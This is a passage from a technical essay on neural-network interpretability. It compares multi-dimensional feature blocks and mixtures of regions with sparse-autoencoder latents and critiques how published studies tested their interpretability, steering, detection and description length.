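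They judge where one activation lies within its region without using the axes. They retrieve the 10 activations closest to it in the local coordinates and the 10 farthest away. Annotators call the position interpretable if the activation shares a concept with its neighbours and that concept is absent or much weaker in the distant group. Rotating the axes does not change the distances, so it does not affect the test. The test is lenient, though. The points farthest from Wednesday on the circle are Saturday and Sunday, so an annotator who saw only a contrast between midweek and the weekend would accept the position, even if the unit confused Wednesday with Tuesday.

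### Are such features harder to understand?

A full explanation of a multi-dimensional feature has to cover the positions as well as the presence of the concept, so it must be longer than an explanation of a single latent. But it replaces the explanations of all the latents that would otherwise tile the circle, each of which a reader would have to go through. The total is shorter only if the positions follow a rule the reader already knows, such as the calendar. In SDXL, Fel and colleagues also found a pretzel block whose positions correspond to different ways of twisting, braiding and knotting the dough. These shapes have no standard order, so the block may be easier to show in pictures than to describe.

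An explanation can still use landmarks when a feature has no preferred axes. If we know where Monday and Tuesday lie, we can work out where the other days lie, whichever way the axes point. Someone first has to find the landmarks from examples, which an ordinary latent doesn't require.

We also can't plot more than three dimensions at once. Fel and colleagues allowed DINOv3 blocks up to 16 directions and measured how many they used in two ways. The average block had a stable rank of about three. This measure depends mainly on the strongest directions, so an overlay with three colours should show most of the strongest variation. But the effective rank of the vanilla and Grassmannian blocks was roughly 10, so three colours may hide a good deal of weaker variation. The same would be true of regions with ten local directions.

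The objection about chance patterns is more serious. A region with ten local directions has 20 ends to label. If a random set of 12 passages had a 5% chance of looking coherent, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of 20 independent sets looked coherent. In the study by Shafran and colleagues, both people and the model rarely answered that there was no pattern. This may be because nearly every local direction means something, or because people and language models can find a theme in almost any 12 passages. Giving the annotators passages from the ends of random directions, or random passages, would help to tell which.

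But positions also give a false explanation more chances to fail. Seven days can go around a circle in 360 orders, ignoring rotations and reflections, and only one of them matches the calendar. Finding all seven days in the right order is therefore less likely to be a coincidence than finding a theme among a dozen passages, which could easily happen by chance.

The main argument for a multi-dimensional unit is that it can replace many fragments. The InceptionV1 block covers what previously took a family of neurons or latents, and it shows how neighbouring orientations are related, which separate labels would not. This benefit depends on the unit containing the whole concept and nothing else, which is often not true of regions. Shafran and colleagues had GPT-5-mini compare 670 regions with their three nearest neighbours. It judged that 61% shared a theme with at least one neighbour and 20%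 with all three.

A reader also has to know what to look for to see the relations inside a block. Fel and colleagues understood the curve and lighting blocks by varying a quantity they could control. With only a cloud of points and some examples, a reader might not recognise that a loop stands for orientation. So we should expect a block to be easier to understand than separate latents when its positions follow a familiar order, and harder when they don't.

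### A test on the weekday circle

A fair comparison would give both kinds of feature the same task and explanations of the same total length. The illustrative test below compares seven latents, one for each day, with a block that contains the weekday plane. Its numbers come from arithmetic, not from an experiment.

The explanations for the seven latents are "mentions of Monday", "mentions of Tuesday" and so on, which total 21 words. The block's explanation could be "a day of the week, from Monday at 0° in steps of 51°", which takes 13 words and leaves room within the same 21 to add "late evening lies towards the next day". The explainer must use its own examples to set the zero point and the direction in which the angle increases. If researchers set these to fit the test passages, the explanation would look better than it is.

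We can score presence by detection, with equal numbers of active and inactive passages. The block counts as active if its length is above zero, and the set of latents counts as active if any of its seven latents is active. Some of the inactive passages should be near misses that mention months or "yesterday".

For position, the judge reads a passage about a day and predicts an angle $\hat{\theta}$. If the true angle is $\theta$, the error is the shorter way round the circle:

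$$e = \min\left(|\hat{\theta} - \theta|,\ 360° - |\hat{\theta} - \theta|\right)$$

The next table shows the average error for several kinds of answer when the days are equally common and lie exactly at their seven points.

| Judge's answers | Average error |
|---|---|
| The right day every time | 0° |
| Always one day too late | 51° |
| A random day | 88° |
| Monday right, but the week runs the wrong way round | 88° |
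| A random angle | 90° |

An explanation that gets the concept, shape and starting point right but the direction of travel wrong is thus no better than guessing, and a detection score would not reveal the mistake.

The seven latents need a score on the same scale. The judge can predict each latent's value from its explanation. We can then add up the decoder directions, weighted by these values, and measure the angle of the sum. To avoid favouring the block, researchers should get the plane and the true angles from a source other than the block. They could fit the plane to separate labelled sentences, as Engels and colleagues did for their circle. The latents still have a small advantage, because their decoder directions supply the positions that the block's explanation has to describe in words.

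If every passage names one day, both explanations should do almost perfectly, and the test can't distinguish them. It needs passages such as "very late on Monday", which may lie between two days. If the true positions were spread evenly around the circle and the judge always chose the nearest day, the average error would be 13 degrees. A perfect explanation of the block could therefore reduce the average error by at most that much, compared with seven neat latents whose explanations only let the judge name the day.

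Real latents may be much less neat. Dalili and Mahdavi found 77 that respond to the names of months, too many to label individually in 21 words. The result would then depend heavily on which latents the researchers included. They should choose the latents by a rule fixed in advance, such as how much each contributes to the plane, because hand-picking seven would favour single directions.

The angle is also unreliable when the activation is close to the centre. A sideways error of 0.1 changes the angle by 6 degrees at a distance of 1 from the centre, but by 27 degrees at a distance of 0.2. We could leave out the weakest activations or give them less weight. Presence and position should remain separate scores, because their average could be fairly high even for a block whose positions nobody can predict.

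A low error would not always show that the days form a circle. An explanation that listed seven unrelated angles, one for each day, might predict positions well even in a random plane, because the name of a day produces similar activations each time and so tends to fall at a similar angle. The rule of equal steps in calendar order is a stricter test, because it works only if the days are arranged that way. Researchers could test both explanations on the weekday plane and on random planes. If the list predicted positions well on every plane but the rule did so only on the weekday plane, that would be good evidence for the circle.

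Predicting an angle makes no sense for the pretzel block, because no known quantity gives the true position. A judge could instead look at three examples and choose which of the first two lies closer to the third. Guessing would be right half the time. The test needs no axes or verbal description, and its difficulty is easy to adjust. The two options can be a close neighbour and a distant point or, for a harder test, two close neighbours.

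## What comparisons of the two kinds of feature have found

On real networks, researchers have mostly compared multi-dimensional units with latents on measures other than interpretability, such as how well a unit detects a class of images or how few bits it takes to describe an activation. Two comparisons measured interpretability, with opposite results. In every case, the researchers had also designed the multi-dimensional method they were testing.

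### One automated test for both

Dalili and Mahdavi ran the *SAEBench* interpretability test on both kinds of feature in GPT-2 small. Their blocks scored 83.2%, and ordinary latents scored between 86.3% and 88.4%.

The gap is larger than it looks, because a judge can score about 71% on this test without any information. Of the points above that baseline, the blocks earned 41% and the latents 52% to 59%. But the baseline may not have been the same for both. Each token activates 20 of the 4,096 blocks, so the average block is active on about one token in 200. If the latents were active less often than this, a cautious judge would have given them a slight advantage.

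The judge predicts only whether a unit is active, so a block's score would not rise even if people could interpret its positions. The result suggests only that a short explanation predicts whether a block is active somewhat less well than it predicts whether a latent is active.

### Whether most active latents are uninterpretable

Shafran and colleagues got a much more favourable result for their mixture of regions. They write in their introduction that on average 75% of the active latents in a sparse autoencoder "were not directly interpretable from the context".

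For each method, they took 50 activations from the Pile and split them into parts. The mixture splits an activation into two parts, the centroid of its region and the local offset from that centroid. The autoencoder gives one part for each active latent. They labelled every part as interpretable or not, then calculated the share of the total length that came from interpretable parts. If the parts are $v_i$ and $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of interpretable ones, the share is

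$$\text{IF} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{I}} \|v_i\|}{\sum_i \|v_i\|}$$

The average was 0.96 for the mixture and 0.29 for the autoencoders.

The 75% seems to be a simple count of latents, while the 0.29 gives more weight to strongly active ones. If both describe the same activations, the interpretable latents made up 25% of the active latents and 29% of the total length, so they were only slightly stronger than the rest. Weak activations often don't fit a latent's explanation, but here many strong latents also failed the test.

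But Shafran and colleagues tested the two methods differently. For a latent, they asked a language model whether the existing Neuronpedia description was relevant to the particular token. Graduate students checked 100 of these answers, and their agreement with the model was substantial (kappa = 0.61). For a local offset, graduate students applied the neighbour test from the previous section. For a centroid, the reference was the language model's own label for the region.

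The test for latents is stricter in at least two ways. First, a latent has to match a description that someone else's software wrote in advance, usually from the latent's strongest activations, so it fails if the description is wrong. A local offset passes if the students can find any shared concept. Second, the language model judges whether the description is relevant to a single token. Bricken and colleagues describe a latent that makes mathematical nouns more likely. A judge could reasonably call the description "mathematical nouns" irrelevant to the token "the", even though the latent makes sense.

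A mixture's score also depends on fewer parts than an autoencoder's. A centroid is a location, so it includes whatever all the activations in the region have in common, and it may be much longer than the offset. If an interpretable centroid has length 10 and an uninterpretable offset has length 4, the mixture still scores 10/14, or 0.71. An autoencoder has no single part like the centroid, so its score depends on many latents.

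The low score for latents still reflects a real difficulty. Someone who looks up a token's active latents on Neuronpedia will find many labels that seem to have nothing to do with the token. The experiment can't show whether the problem lies in the labels or in the latents themselves. A fairer comparison would use a test that doesn't need descriptions for either kind of feature, such as Paulo and Belrose's intruder test.

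A simple description is also less useful if it leaves out much of the activation. Shafran and colleagues compared reconstruction errors on 10 million activations from Wikipedia. The table gives the mean squared error for the public autoencoders, the largest mixtures, and a baseline that replaces each activation with the average of its cluster.

| Model and layer | Sparse autoencoder | Mixture, 32,000 regions | Cluster averages |
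|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 6 | 0.592 | 0.800 | 1.104 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 4.595 | 4.477 | 5.966 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 8 | 0.023 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 22 | 0.038 | 0.045 | 0.066 |

According to the paper's text, the autoencoders had the lower error in every setting, but in its table the mixture had the lower error in two of the four layers. In layer 8 of Llama, even the cluster averages had less than a quarter of the autoencoder's error, which suggests a problem with that autoencoder or with how it was run. In two of the other three layers, the errors were close enough that the simpler mixture doesn't seem to lose much accuracy. In the third, layer 6 of Gemma, the mixture's error was about a third higher than the autoencoder's.

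### Locating information

A unit could be hard to describe and still pick out something the model uses. Shafran and colleagues tested this on the tasks from the public benchmark MIB, mentioned in the previous section. In these tasks, a method must find where the activation encodes the continent, country or language of a place, or the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. DBM and DAS are supervised methods. DBM uses labelled examples to choose among the activation's existing coordinates, and DAS uses them to learn new directions.

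| Model | Information | PCA | Sparse autoencoder | Mixture | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| | Language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| | Country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| | Answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| | Language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
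| | Country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| | Answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The mixture beat the sparse autoencoder on all eight tasks, by 4 to 15 points. However, Shafran and colleagues trained new, small mixtures with 25 to 250 regions on the benchmark's own training examples, and reported the best combination of settings. They took the autoencoders' scores from the paper that introduced the benchmark. Those autoencoders were large and presumably trained on general text, so they had to capture the same information along with everything else that a language model represents.

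A further check casts doubt on whether the regions explain the advantage on the first three tasks. Shafran and colleagues also fitted a single factor analyzer, which is a mixture with only one region, and it matched the full mixture on continent, country and language. On answer position it reached only about 35% in both models, against 80.2% and 70.5% for the full mixture. Having several regions therefore clearly helped with answer position, but even on that task PCA did better than the mixture in Llama and better than the sparse autoencoders in both models.

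### Steering towards a region

Shafran and colleagues also compared the two kinds of unit at steering, with 250 regions or latents from each of two layers in each model. The model continued the words "I think that" while they changed its activations. For a latent with direction $d$, they added a multiple of the direction. For a region with centroid $\mu$, they moved the activation part of the way towards the centroid:

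$$x \to x + \alpha d \qquad \text{or} \qquad x \to (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\mu$$

They tried a range of values for $\alpha$, with eight continuations for each. GPT-4o-mini rated how well the text expressed the unit's description and how fluent it was, each from 0 to 2, and the final score was the harmonic mean of the two ratings at the best $\alpha$. In Gemma, the median score for regions was roughly double that for latents. In Llama, it was about a third higher, except at layer 8. Prompting the model to discuss the concept worked better than either regions or latents.

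Much of the advantage seems to come from the kind of change, as a smaller experiment with 100 units from layer 18 of Gemma shows. These are average scores:

| Unit | Adding a multiple | Moving part of the way |
|---|---|---|
| Regions (32,000 in the mixture) | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Latents | 0.20 | 0.18 |

When both methods added a multiple, the latents scored higher. When each method used its better procedure, the regions scored 0.24 and the latents 0.20, but the standard deviations across units were about 0.2, so a difference of this size could be chance in a sample of 100. The main experiment was larger, and its gap in medians is more convincing.

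The regions scored higher than latents on the concept rating but slightly lower on fluency. In Gemma, their average fluency was between 0.84 and 0.90, compared with 0.97 and 1.00 for latents. We would expect lower fluency because moving halfway to a centroid replaces half of the original activation with the typical activation for some topic, so the model keeps less information about the sentence it was writing.

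These results also provide little evidence about multi-dimensional features themselves, because a centroid is a single point. Shafran and colleagues steered with the local directions, as in the film-genre example in the previous section, but only as illustrations. The descriptions may also have affected the results, as in the steering study by Wang and colleagues, because those for regions and latents came from different procedures.

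### Detecting classes of images

Fel and colleagues compared their blocks with single directions on the last layer of the image model DINOv3. Their baseline was the same featurizer with one direction in each block, which isolates the effect of block size better than a comparison with another group's autoencoder would. Because of this design, the baseline's units could take negative values, unlike ordinary latents.

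One comparison used F1 to find the unit that best detects each of the 1,000 classes in the ImageNet collection of photographs. Blocks did better than single directions at every number of active units, and their advantage grew with block size.

Fel and colleagues had to turn a block's several coordinates into one number to get a yes-or-no answer from it. For each class, they fitted a direction inside the block using images labelled with that class. An image's score was the highest value along this direction in any of its 196 patches. A single-direction unit needs no fitting because its value is already one number.

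The extra step of fitting a direction gives blocks an advantage that has little to do with how readable they are. One block containing the weekday circle could be the best detector for all seven days, because a different direction can be fitted for each day, while a latent for Monday can detect only Monday. The result shows that a block contains the information needed to recognise a class, and that a simple classifier trained on labels can extract it. A reader without labels would have to find the right direction unaided. Fel and colleagues could have made the comparison more even by letting the baseline combine as many latents as the block has directions, with weights fitted in the same way.

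When a linear classifier could use all the units instead of one, the featurizers' codes did better than the raw DINOv3 activations at classification. They did almost as well as the raw activations at semantic segmentation and depth estimation.

### Smoothness of concept maps

Many properties of a scene, such as shade or the surface of an object, extend over neighbouring patches. Fel and colleagues reasoned that a unit for such a property should therefore be active in connected areas rather than scattered spots. For each image, they mapped the strength of the eight most active units on a 14-by-14 grid, rescaled the maps to the same overall magnitude, and added up the differences between neighbouring patches, so that a smaller total meant a smoother map. With 64 active units, the maps for four-direction blocks were about five times smoother than those for single directions.

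The maps for blocks are probably smoother partly because they show only the length of a block's coordinate vector and leave out its direction. Suppose four patches in a row each show a different part of an arch. A block for arches could have length 1 in all four patches while its direction changes from one part to the next, so the absolute differences in length between neighboring patches add up to 0. If an ordinary autoencoder has one latent for each part, the latent for the second patch has the values 0, 1, 0, 0, and its differences add up to 2.

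A smooth map makes it easier to see where a concept is, but we could make a similar map from single-direction units by grouping those that belong together and taking the length of their combined values. Comparing blocks with these groups, and with random groups of the same size, would show how much of the fivefold difference depends on learning blocks during training.

### Description length as a neutral measure

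Reconstruction improves with every addition to the model, so it can't show whether blocks are better than single directions. In the experiments of Fel and colleagues, explained variance rose with the number of blocks, the number active at once and the size of each block. Comparing the two at the same number of active units is no fairer, because sixteen active four-direction blocks use 64 numbers, while sixteen active latents use 16.

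They therefore turned to description length, which earlier work had already applied to sparse autoencoders. Imagine sending an activation to someone who has the same featurizer, accurately enough for some purpose. The better featurizer is the one that needs fewer bits. For $G$ blocks with $k$ active, the total is

$$L = \log_2\binom{G}{k} + L_{\text{code}} + L_{\text{residual}} + \frac{1}{N}L_{\text{dictionary}}$$

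The first term is the number of bits needed to specify which blocks are active. The second is the number needed for their coordinates, the third for whatever the reconstruction missed, and the last for the directions themselves, shared among all $N$ activations. Encoding a number with variance $\sigma^2$ takes about $\frac{1}{2}\log_2(1 + \sigma^2/\delta)$ bits, where $\delta$ is the allowed error, so a coordinate whose variance is 15 times the allowed error takes 2 bits.

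This measure puts blocks and latents on one scale. A larger block has more coordinates to send but leaves less unexplained, and the measure counts both. Naming the active directions also takes fewer bits when they always switch on in groups. Suppose two featurizers each have 32,768 directions and use 64 at a time. Naming the active ones takes 664 bits if each direction is its own unit, but 164 bits if the directions come in blocks of four, because then only 16 of the 8,192 blocks have to be named.

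To decide how much error to allow, Fel and colleagues rounded DINOv3's activations more and more coarsely and checked when simple classifiers began to fail. Classifying images and dividing them into labelled areas hardly suffered as long as explained variance stayed above about 0.8, but depth estimation needed about 0.9 to keep 95% of its accuracy. They used 0.8 for the main comparison.

At this accuracy, the Grassmannian featurizer described activations in fewer bits than its single-direction version, for every total number of blocks and every number of active blocks. The best block size was two to four directions, and it shrank as the number of blocks grew. Fel and colleagues report similar results for the other two versions, but their appendix puts the best size for the vanilla version at one, two or three, so a single direction seems to have done best in some settings. They write that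 the number of bits changes little near the best size, and they consider the direction of the effect more reliable than any particular size.

Their comparison also keeps the total number of blocks and the number of active blocks fixed as block size grows. At four directions per block, the featurizer therefore has four times as many directions as the single-direction version. The measure penalizes the extra directions, but the plotted gap still does not correspond to the 500-bit saving in the example above, which compares featurizers with equal numbers of directions. A single-direction featurizer with four times as many units might close some of the gap, since Fel and colleagues found that the reconstruction advantage of blocks shrank as the number of blocks rose.

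### Whether shorter means easier to understand

The argument that it does rests mainly on the first term. To learn what an activation contains, a person has to look up each active unit, and reading 16 explanations takes less work than reading 64. If the 64 latents are fragments of 16 concepts, the person reading them also has to work out which ones belong together.

The other terms have little to do with understanding. A compressed file is much shorter than the original text, but nobody can read it. Coordinates take the same number of bits whether or not their axes mean anything. A circle of weekdays in random order would take as many bits as one in calendar order, although only the calendar order follows a rule that a reader already knows.

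In the formula, millions of activations share the dictionary, so it adds almost nothing to the total. But a person has to learn what each block means before the dictionary saves any effort, and a block with several dimensions takes longer to learn than a latent for a single word. If the person looks at only a few dozen activations, this learning could be the largest part of the work.

Description length therefore does not assume that either blocks or latents are the right units. It measures how well the units match regularities in the activations. Understandable units may well match them, but units that nobody understands can too.

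### How many dimensions a block uses

As the previous section mentioned, the average DINOv3 block with 16 directions had a stable rank of about three but, in two of the three versions, an effective rank of roughly 10. If $C$ is the covariance matrix of a block's coordinates, with eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$, the stable rank is

$$\frac{\|C\|_F^2}{\|C\|_2^2} = \frac{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}{\lambda_1^2}$$

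The measure is 1 if a block uses only one direction and equals the size of the block if it uses all its directions equally. Its average levelled off between two and four as the blocks grew. Fel and colleagues conclude that concepts in DINOv3 are on average roughly three-dimensional, and suggest that this may reflect the spatial nature of vision.

That number depends heavily on the measure. The stable rank squares the eigenvalues, so weaker directions count for little, while the effective rank depends on how evenly the variance is spread. Both figures can therefore describe the same block. For example, if each direction has 80% of the variance of the one before, the stable rank is 2.8 and the effective rank is 10.7. The variance keeps falling at the same rate after the third direction, and the first three together hold only half of it.

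The group lasso version used far fewer directions, with an effective rank of about 2.7 out of 16. Its penalty shrinks the blocks and concentrates each on a few directions. Since all three versions learned from the same activations, this difference comes from the featurizers, not the concepts.

The stable rank shows that blocks use more than one direction on average. This counts against the view that one direction per concept is enough for this model, unless the blocks combine separate concepts, since two unrelated directions in the same block would also raise its rank. Blocks made from random directions would be a useful baseline, because they too would have a rank above 1. An average of three could also come from many blocks that are close to one-dimensional and some that have many more dimensions.

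### Months, absorption and few coordinates

Dalili and Mahdavi made the comparison most directly about tiling. They looked for units that respond to month names in Mistral 7B, and found 77 such latents in an existing autoencoder and eight such blocks in their own. On month names, the two blocks that contribute most to representing months accounted for 67% of the total length of the eight, while the 12 main latents accounted for 28% of the activity. When they averaged the most important block's activations for each month, the twelve averages formed a ring in calendar order.

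Two blocks are much easier to examine than 77 latents, but the count exaggerates the difference because each block contains several directions. If these blocks have six directions each, like the ones for GPT-2, then eight blocks contain 48 directions. Different teams trained the two autoencoders, so other differences in training could also have affected the numbers. The ring is the stronger result, because a single block contains a structure that is spread over many latents in the other autoencoder. Twelve months can be arranged in a ring in almost 20 million orders, so the calendar order is not a coincidence.

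Dalili and Mahdavi also found less absorption in their autoencoders for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B than in ordinary ones. This fits the usual explanation of absorption, that training for sparsity favors one active latent over two. Using extra coordinates within an active block doesn't make the code less sparse, so the block for months can stay active on "May", with the position inside the block indicating which month it is. Sparsity still favors absorption between blocks, since each token can activate only a limited number of them.

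The comparison was repeated on GPT-2 with matched budgets, and the members of a family of concepts were predicted from a few coordinates. Blocks again had less absorption than single directions, and their coordinates gave more accurate predictions, but the blocks reconstructed the activations less well.

The months of the year show why a few coordinates from a block can do so well. If the twelve months are equally common and lie on a circle, two coordinates are enough to identify every one of them. Two latents, one for January and one for February, identify those two months but leave the other ten indistinguishable, so the best possible accuracy is 25%. An autoencoder scores better on this test if it keeps a family together, which Dalili and Mahdavi designed theirs to do. The coordinates don't have to make sense to a person, because a classifier learns from labelled examples where each month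 lies, just as it learned the class directions in DINOv3.

The loss in reconstruction matters for the same reason as in the mixture. Blocks restrict which directions can be active together, so they allow fewer combinations for the same number of active coordinates. Someone studying how the model calculates with dates might readily accept a less complete account of everything else in return for a cleaner account of the months, but someone searching for an unknown cause of a behaviour might not.

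### Examples from bilinear autoencoders

Dooms and Gauderis give four examples of subspaces that their quadratic latents find. In one, different senses of "new" form a triangle, and in another, the first digits of years lie around a circle whose centre is not at the origin. The other two, for subordinating conjunctions such as "because" and for negated verbs, look linear.

The autoencoder was designed to find curved shapes but also returned two linear ones, which is encouraging because it suggests that the method doesn't force every concept onto a curve. But these are examples for display, and they aren't compared with matching latents from an ordinary autoencoder. They show that people can make sense of some of the subspaces. Measuring how often people can do so, and whether they would do as well or better with single directions, would require a random sample and the same test for both kinds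 of feature.

### Checks by other researchers

The multi-dimensional method did better both in the comparison that fitted mixtures to the MIB benchmark and in the one that fitted class directions inside DINOv3 blocks. Even careful experiments call for caution when a method's designers run them, because designers usually know how to get the best from their own method and they choose what to measure.

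Fel and colleagues, who designed a competing method, provide something closer to an outside check. They tested the mixture as well as their own blocks and found that, besides doing poorly on sums of shapes, the mixture needs many bits to describe an activation. It gives every region some responsibility, and the description has to include all of these numbers. Keeping only the most likely region shortened the description considerably, with little effect on explained variance. This criticism concerns efficiency, not whether regions are easier to interpret. The check also isn't fully independent, because Atticus Geiger co-wrote both papers.
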